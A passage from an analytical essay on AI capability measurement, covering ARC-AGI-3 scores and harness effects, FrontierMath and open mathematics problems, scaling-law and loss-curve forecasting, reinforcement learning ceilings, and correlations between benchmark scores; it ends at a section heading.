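ARC-AGI-3 also separated models that ARC-AGI-2 could not. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 percent. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.4 and 2.6 percent. The page does not list which harness each model used, which could account for part of the difference but is unlikely to account for all 70 points. On ARC-AGI-2 alone, the two models would have seemed about equally able to handle new puzzles.

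### What the harness was hiding

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, treated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent as a sign that AI still struggled with "fluid" intelligence, the ability to handle what one has not learned before.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled too, since the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved math problems that had long been open. They read through its attempts and found two causes in the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, including what the model had seen on earlier levels.

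The model played the public games again with two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products. One kept its reasoning, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness made for ARC or containing knowledge about it, but considered general settings that every customer can use fair. The foundation now reports results with both harnesses.

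ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest comparison, because it covers one model at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Harness that preserves reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the standard harness, the score varied by 45 points depending on how hard the model thought, but effort made almost no difference when the model could keep its earlier reasoning. Presumably, much of the extra thinking in the standard harness went into rediscovering things the model had already worked out.

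GPT-6 Astra had the ability all along, since the weights were the same in both columns and nothing in the second harness told the model how to play. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only short notes to go on would also look slow to learn. Earlier models had the ability only in part. With preserved reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored an estimated 30 percent on the semi-private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, so most of the improvement between July and September came from the model. Scores in the standard harness support this, rising from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

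A harness can also add ability that the model lacks. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 percent with and without the harness. The researchers' strategies happened to suit the first game, so the researchers had done some of the generalizing.

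The same worry applies to NVIDIA (2026), which reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. The 30 percent appears to be for the semi-private games, while the 100 percent is for the 25 public ones. The foundation had already released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games just by replaying people's moves. NVIDIA also used the same agent to speed up software for its chips, which is better evidence of generality than the score.

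An observer can often tell the two kinds of harness apart by asking whether the help would be useful in a different game. A place for the model to keep its own notes would be useful in other games, but a list of tips for grid puzzles might not be. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is narrow until someone has tested that model with a working memory. The forecasters who took 7.8 percent as a limit were measuring the model and its harness together.

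### Generality or practice

In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". By April 2026 his foundation credited reasoning models with some real ability to adapt, but said they could automate a field only if the model already contained a good deal of knowledge about it and answers could be checked exactly and automatically. The foundation said that human reasoning has no such limits, and that because the models do, companies would have to automate new fields one at a time, by paying for data and automatic checks.

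Results from the next few months fit this view poorly. The games use almost no domain knowledge, and ARC Prize had expected even a system that could solve them to need many more actions than people. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation acknowledged that it had been wrong and called the result "a major milestone".

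The foundation still declined to call the model generally intelligent. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win, unlike most situations outside a test. intenex objected that a model and harness that together score nearly perfectly on such a famous test must count as general intelligence in effect. But the foundation had written at the launch that saturating the test would not prove this, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. The complaint is stronger against the foundation's forecasts, which the models overtook within six months.

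The more serious objection is that the model may have practiced on similar games. A program can check whether a player has won, so developers could have generated huge numbers of such games and trained on them, as they may have done with the grid puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) had already made this argument about the earlier tests. OpenAI has not published what GPT-6 Astra trained on. Earlier practice could also explain the model's efficiency, so its efficiency doesn't settle the question.

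The notes GPT-6 Astra kept are more informative. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record the objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. In a separate setup that let it run code, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes and added the rules of combat when it met them. It then wrote code to predict how the patrols would move, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. Practice on other games could not have supplied this game's rules, so the model must have learned them as it played.

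Through practice, a system could have learned to try things, write down what happens, build a model and test it. Frieder's system shows how much such a method can achieve. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with no weights trained on the test games, and it kept its confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The method may not account for the whole result, though, because one of the system's selected entries used weights from further reinforcement learning.

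If the method works only on grid games, then GPT-6 Astra resembles DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned new tasks as fast as people but only in its own simulated world. If the method works in any setting where a system can try things and see the results, it is close to what a system needs to keep generalizing. The ARC scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. One reason to favor the second reading is that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra as a general-purpose model, not a game-playing system, and it also set records in mathematics and computer use. A direct test would be to present the same kind of problem in a different format, such as an unfamiliar machine described only in sound or text, and check whether the model still learns as quickly.

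### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI keeps most of the problems in its FrontierMath mathematics test secret. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 percent.

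A test's secrecy depends on who can see its problems. OpenAI paid for the creation of the original FrontierMath problems and had access to many of them. Even if a secret problem never leaks, it has a known solution, and its author may have built it entirely from published ideas.

An open problem avoids the first of these weaknesses because nobody has the answer. It also meets Chollet's stricter standard because it is new to the developers too. In 2026, such problems began to be solved in quick succession. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent on the ARC games, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks of points and lines. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

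Like the famous game-playing programs, these cases are a biased sample. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) reduced this problem by starting from a list of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Of these, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, during the wave of AI results, which is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

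Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This count does not support the idea that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, where a single object that breaks a rule is enough.

These results show that current models can do more than repeat or slightly rearrange solutions that people have already written down. In July 2026, the same model did very poorly at simple games while proving theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, so a weak result on one unfamiliar task can be misleading.

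These proofs are less useful for deciding how far the ability will spread. Mathematics meets both of the foundation's conditions for automation, since models have been trained on an enormous amount of it and a proof checker can verify whether their proofs are correct. Chollet could therefore accept every one of these proofs and keep his view that progress depends on automatic checks, while someone who expects general ability to keep growing would have predicted them too. The two views differ on tasks without automatic checks, such as deciding which question is worth asking. djbinder's list doesn't test that, because people had posed all 100 problems on it. According to Faisal, the foundation is designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, around tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

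## Extrapolating performance from scaling curves

A test score describes an existing model. To predict what a later one will do, researchers usually plot how performance changed as earlier models got more training, then extend the curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a plot. If a system has reached a plateau, its curve should have flattened, so a curve that is still improving looks like a promising sign that the system will keep generalizing.

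### Loss and its floor

The best-established scaling laws predict loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average of these values over a large text is the loss, also called log-perplexity. The value is 0.69 for a word the model gave a 50 percent chance and 2.30 for a word it gave a 10 percent chance.

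In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

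The team's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would take about 100 times as much computing power. The formula then gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The extra computing power would halve the avoidable loss.

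The floor is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts and got a better fit with a floor of 1.82. The new constants put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, close to the original 1.94. But the new floor is slightly above the 1.81 that the original constants predict for the larger model, so by the new formula no increase in size or data would reach that loss. The floor can only be estimated from a fit, because nobody can train an infinitely large model, and small changes in the fit move it a long way relative to the gains still available.

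Even an exact loss floor, $E$, would not limit competence. $E$ measures how unpredictable text is for the best possible predictor. For example, no predictor can be sure which word follows "My favorite color is". A model at the floor would predict the next line of a proof as well as the preceding text allows, which could require great mathematical skill.

Large gains in skill can also have little effect on the loss. Suppose one word in 1,000 can be predicted only by solving a hard problem, and a new model raises the probability of those words from 10 to 90 percent. This lowers the average loss by only $(\ln 9)/1000$, or about 0.002, even though the new model usually solves hard problems that the old one usually failed.

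For the same reason, we can't tell from a smooth loss curve which skills a model will gain next. Under the quantization model, it would gain them in order of how often they help to predict text, but support for that theory is limited. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

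Narrow systems have smooth scaling curves too. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength followed a power law in both agent size and computing power. The agents' curves would look as encouraging as those of language models, though each agent could only ever play one game. Steady improvement is therefore evidence against a plateau on the tasks being measured, but very little evidence of breadth.

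### From loss to test scores

Forecasting a test score is more useful than forecasting loss, and harder. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate would approach zero as a power of computing power $C$:

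$$-\operatorname{average}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one shown in OpenAI's report, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the method predicts performance on only part of the test, not the full score.

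In the same report, extrapolation would have failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but it got nearly everything right.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models scored near zero or at chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 stayed near zero until they reached 13 billion weights. The paper defines emergent abilities as those that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If such abilities are common, a scaling curve that is flat at zero may still rise sharply at larger sizes.

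Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps in performance come from how testers score answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, the score is roughly the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power.

| Accuracy on each digit | Answers with all five digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
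| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

The values in the left column can rise steadily while those in the right column seem to jump. Over 92 percent of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. GPT-3's improvement on sums looked smooth when partly correct answers earned credit.

The disagreement is partly about what matters. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits, so the jump is real for the user even if the underlying change is gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues' point matters more to a forecaster, because partial credit can reveal progress while the ordinary score is still zero. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some improvements stayed abrupt even with partial credit.

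Lourie and colleagues also counted how often the simple approach works, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores followed the expected curve, improving smoothly and predictably, on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped late, or were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a web collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the order reversed.

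Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models covered too small a range of losses to reveal the trend, and flat scores over such a short range are poor evidence of a plateau.

Given the 39 percent figure, someone who sees a smooth curve on one test cannot assume the next test will have one. But the figure is not an estimate of how often a leading laboratory's forecasts succeed, because the models were mostly small, and scores on tests that are hard for a model with a billion weights may change more regularly for larger models.

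Models with the same loss often get similar scores, but there are exceptions. Xu and colleagues found that smaller models could score higher on a Chinese-language exam than larger ones with the same training loss, perhaps because the smaller models had needed more training to reach that loss. On school mathematics problems, models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) did better than models with the same loss whose rate had been gradually lowered. Veličković (2026) gives further evidence that developers should not choose between models by loss alone.

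### Better forecasts of known tests

A test mixes easy and hard questions, which models learn at different stages, so one curve may fit the total badly. Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, forecast groups of similar questions separately. They trained nine models with between 122 million and 70 billion weights, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest:

1. Each small model answered every question 100 times, which gave its pass rate on that question.
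2. An algorithm grouped questions whose pass rates changed in similar ways as the models grew.
3. The researchers fitted a curve to each group, and dropped groups that had shown too little improvement to extrapolate.
4. They extended the remaining curves to the 70-billion-weight model, then used the relation between scores on the retained questions and scores on the whole test to estimate the full result.

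The curve for each group was

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Here a floor does limit the score, because $c$ is the loss that remains on the test's own answers, not on text in general. With four choices per question and $c = 0.1$, accuracy can never exceed $0.25 + 0.75e^{-0.1}$, or about 93 percent.

Across eight tests, the forecasts were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and 2.68 at worst. Forecasting by way of the overall loss instead gave an average error of 5.29 points. The method was less accurate when the researchers used question groups from their ordinary models to predict a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, slightly worse than a simpler method's largest error.

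The last step also uses information that may not exist for the most advanced models. Xu and colleagues could calibrate the relation between part of a test and the whole using results from Qwen2-72B, another company's finished model of similar size. A laboratory training the world's most capable model has no comparable model to use.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict performance instead of choosing a formula. The network was trained on 9,504 records of how other models' accuracy changed during training. It takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Two models can have the same average loss but very different sets of these probabilities.

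On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Standard S-shaped formulas were off by 3.56 points, even though they were given the future loss. The formulas' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network was also more accurate than the formulas on the unfamiliar families, including on a model with a partly different architecture. Its uncertainty estimates were useful too, since 77.6 percent of results fell within ranges meant to contain 80 percent.

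Both repairs make forecasts for known tests much better, but neither extends far beyond those tests. Hu and colleagues' network could forecast performance on 13 tasks it had not trained on, but it still needed each model's early scores on them. Predicting performance in a domain this way therefore requires an existing test for that domain and a model's scores on it.

### Curves with a ceiling

Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Forecasts of that stage need a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time looking for one. They settled on an S-curve, written here with slightly different symbols:

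$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before this training, $R_{\max}$ is the estimated ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power that produces half the possible gain, and $s$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours. The rest of the run closely followed the extended curve.

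Very different ceilings can fit the same early results, so a ceiling estimated this way may not help an observer recognize a plateau in advance. The table shows two invented systems that both start at 20 percent. System 1 has a ceiling of 50 percent, with $C_{\text{mid}} = 10$ and $s = 1$. System 2 has a ceiling of 80 percent, with $C_{\text{mid}} = 36$ and $s = 0.83$.

| Thousands of processor hours | System 1 (%) | System 2 (%) |
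|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| 100 | 47.3 | 62.0 |
| 1,000 | 49.7 | 76.4 |

Through 8,000 hours the systems are never more than 0.3 points apart, which is less than the chance variation on most tests, so no statistical method could reliably distinguish them using those four results. An extrapolation becomes trustworthy only after the curve has clearly begun to bend, when much of the improvement has already happened. Khatri and colleagues' successful forecast covered only a doubling of computing power and started from a long run.

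The estimated ceilings were also specific to a training recipe rather than fixed properties of the model. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models and longer reasoning also raised it, though longer reasoning slowed early progress. Some recipes that led at first had lower ceilings than others. Someone who fitted a curve before the change in precision would have correctly identified a plateau but attributed it to the wrong cause.

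The pass rates came from mathematics problems held out from the collection the model trained on, so the ceiling applies to that kind of problem. A model could level off on these problems while still improving in other subjects, or the reverse.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, the model should solve only problems that the pretrained model could already solve with enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting models try each problem up to hundreds of times and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts.

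With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With many, the original models caught up and usually solved more problems. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, success per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Problem 2, success per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 1.5% | 30% |
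| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training has made the model 20 times as good on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Yue and colleagues found this pattern with several training algorithms, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They concluded that this training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. A model could, however, learn to solve problems it could not solve before by imitating a stronger model.

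One reply is that the original models sometimes reached the right answer by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Under this scoring, the trained model stayed ahead on mathematics competitions even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked a sample of the hardest problems by hand. For most of them, they found at least one valid solution by the original model, so luck explains some of the result but probably not all of it.

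Others argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model showed the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

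The cleanest evidence for new skills comes from an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have seen them in pretraining. They first taught a model each operation separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, the model could combine more than two, and this skill carried over to a different kind of task whose basic operations it knew. Imitation training on the same problems did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning therefore gave the model a new ability without teaching it any new basic operations.

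Even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems, better reliability can amount to a new ability on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 100 steps in a row about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed in 37 percent of attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Perhaps a pretrained model would eventually write such a proof too, but no one could run enough attempts to find out, and the answer would make no difference to a mathematician. The finding is more useful as a warning about breadth, because if reinforcement learning mostly combines and strengthens what pretraining supplied, it should help least in subjects that pretraining hardly covered.

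### The reported stall of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many readers concluded that AI progress was ending.

The published scaling laws gave no special reason to expect a stall, but they implied small gains. With the Chinchilla constants, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss from 1.94 to only about 1.86. Outsiders could not check whether real models matched these predictions, because the leading laboratories kept their losses secret.

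OpenAI released its figures two years later in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and they support the press reports, at least for that company. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on held-out code from OpenAI's own software was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Raschka instead read the chart as proof that pretraining was not plateauing, but most of the fall came with the later models.

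The capabilities of Anthropic's models kept improving while their loss was nearly flat. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the losses alongside scores on a capability index that Anthropic calculates by combining many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare losses only within a company.

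| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025) estimated that performance on practical tasks was improving faster than loss, partly because developers had shifted their efforts to reinforcement learning and better data.

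Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took more care to avoid mistaking noise for a trend. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

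In November 2024, a forecaster who extended either the loss curve or the older capability trend would have underestimated the progress to come. The best clue was a set of charts OpenAI had published that September, which showed o1's score on a mathematics competition rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The charts covered one kind of problem and could not show how far the gains would spread, but they were good evidence that developers had found a new way to improve models while they were having trouble with the old one.

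### When the method changes

New methods are a regular part of the trend in AI capabilities. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan considers a model's loss a much better guide to its abilities than the total computing power used to train it, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

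Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains what a better method does to a scaling curve. It moves the whole curve, so that a model needs less computing power to reach the same level. If the new method is $m$ times as efficient, its loss at computing power $C$ is

$$L_{\text{new}}(C) = L_{\text{old}}(mC)$$

A forecaster can estimate $L_{\text{old}}$ very precisely from old models and still learn nothing about $m$, because none of those models used the new method.

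Chinchilla itself is an example. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, using nearly as much computing power. The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. DeepMind raised the score on the MMLU exams from 60 to 67.5 percent just by using a smaller network and more data. Anyone extrapolating from a curve drawn through models built in Gopher's proportions would have missed this improvement.

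The size of the shift can also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network for processing text. At about $10^{15}$ operations, using the transformer was equivalent to having 6 times as much computing power. At $10^{17}$ it was equivalent to having 28 times as much, and extrapolating to the scale of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer gives 91 times. A team that compared the two only in small experiments would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scales.

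In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data collections from the same years. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The same concern applies to these figures, which they measured at $10^{19}$ operations using fairly easy tests. If some improvements to models help mainly at large scale, as the transformer did, models could account for a larger share of the gains in leading systems. Either way, the formula $L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b$ includes the amount of data but not its quality, so it could not have predicted gains from better data.

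OpenAI's loss curve also steepened in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February. Over nine months, the old rate would have predicted a drop of 0.017, while the new rate gives 0.117.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Anthropic's figures make an artifact less likely, because its curve became steeper too. Its models' loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model that November.

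The LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation for the steep section is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the rise is catch-up and should not continue at the same rate. According to overfeed.news, however, Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

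An earlier break suggests some caution about extending the new line. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability trend sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with each roughly straight before and after. If both breaks came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, the apparent continuing acceleration across the industry was one change of method counted twice. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found that the 2026 fall in loss has not produced an equally large acceleration in capability scores.

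Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, so this forecast may soon be tested. But he does not name the capabilities, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the forecast, including more progress in mathematics and programming, where models are already strong. A much better test of whether falling loss brings wider competence would be to list in advance some tasks outside those fields and the loss at which models should begin to do them.

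## Whether scores on different tests rise and fall together

If a line of models is gaining wider competence, its scores on unrelated tests should improve together. Psychologists have long studied a similar pattern in people, where someone who does well on a vocabulary test is also likely to do well on spatial puzzles and memory tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores. Several groups have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a test taker.

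### What a first component is

Suppose four invented models take three tests.

| Model | Math | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Here it weights the tests equally, so it ranks the models by their averages. If we replace each score with the model's average, the law scores stay the same and every other score is off by 10 points. The average on each test is 50. The squared distances of the original scores from 50 add up to 6,800, and the squared errors after the replacement add up to 800, so the first component explains 6,000/6,800, or 88 percent, of the variation.

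A second component, the difference between math and coding, accounts for the other 12 percent. Models A and D are relatively better at math, while B and C are relatively better at coding. Factor analysis, a closely related method, is also used to find a few hidden quantities that explain many scores.

The table can't show why the scores rise together. A single general skill may have improved from A to D, or D's developer may have spent more on training data for each of the three subjects.

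### The first studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted the factors as comprehension (33 percent of the variation), predicting text (31 percent) and reasoning (17 percent). Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which would be unexpected if a single ability determined all the scores.

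The sample was small, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three factors also fit the data poorly. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, their fit was 0.70 on a standard measure where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac used many more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on their 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66 percent of the variation. They also expected to find four narrower abilities but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

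The general factor looks stronger than the human one partly because the tests were so alike. Nine of the 12 came from the MMLU exams, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this probably inflated the result, but they add that the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, even though they are also alike.

Epoch AI later compared a more varied set of benchmarks by how they rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The second figure is nearly as high as the first, but almost any two tests will rank models in the same order when those models range from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Rankings are more likely to differ between tests that cover only recent models.

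### One number for each model

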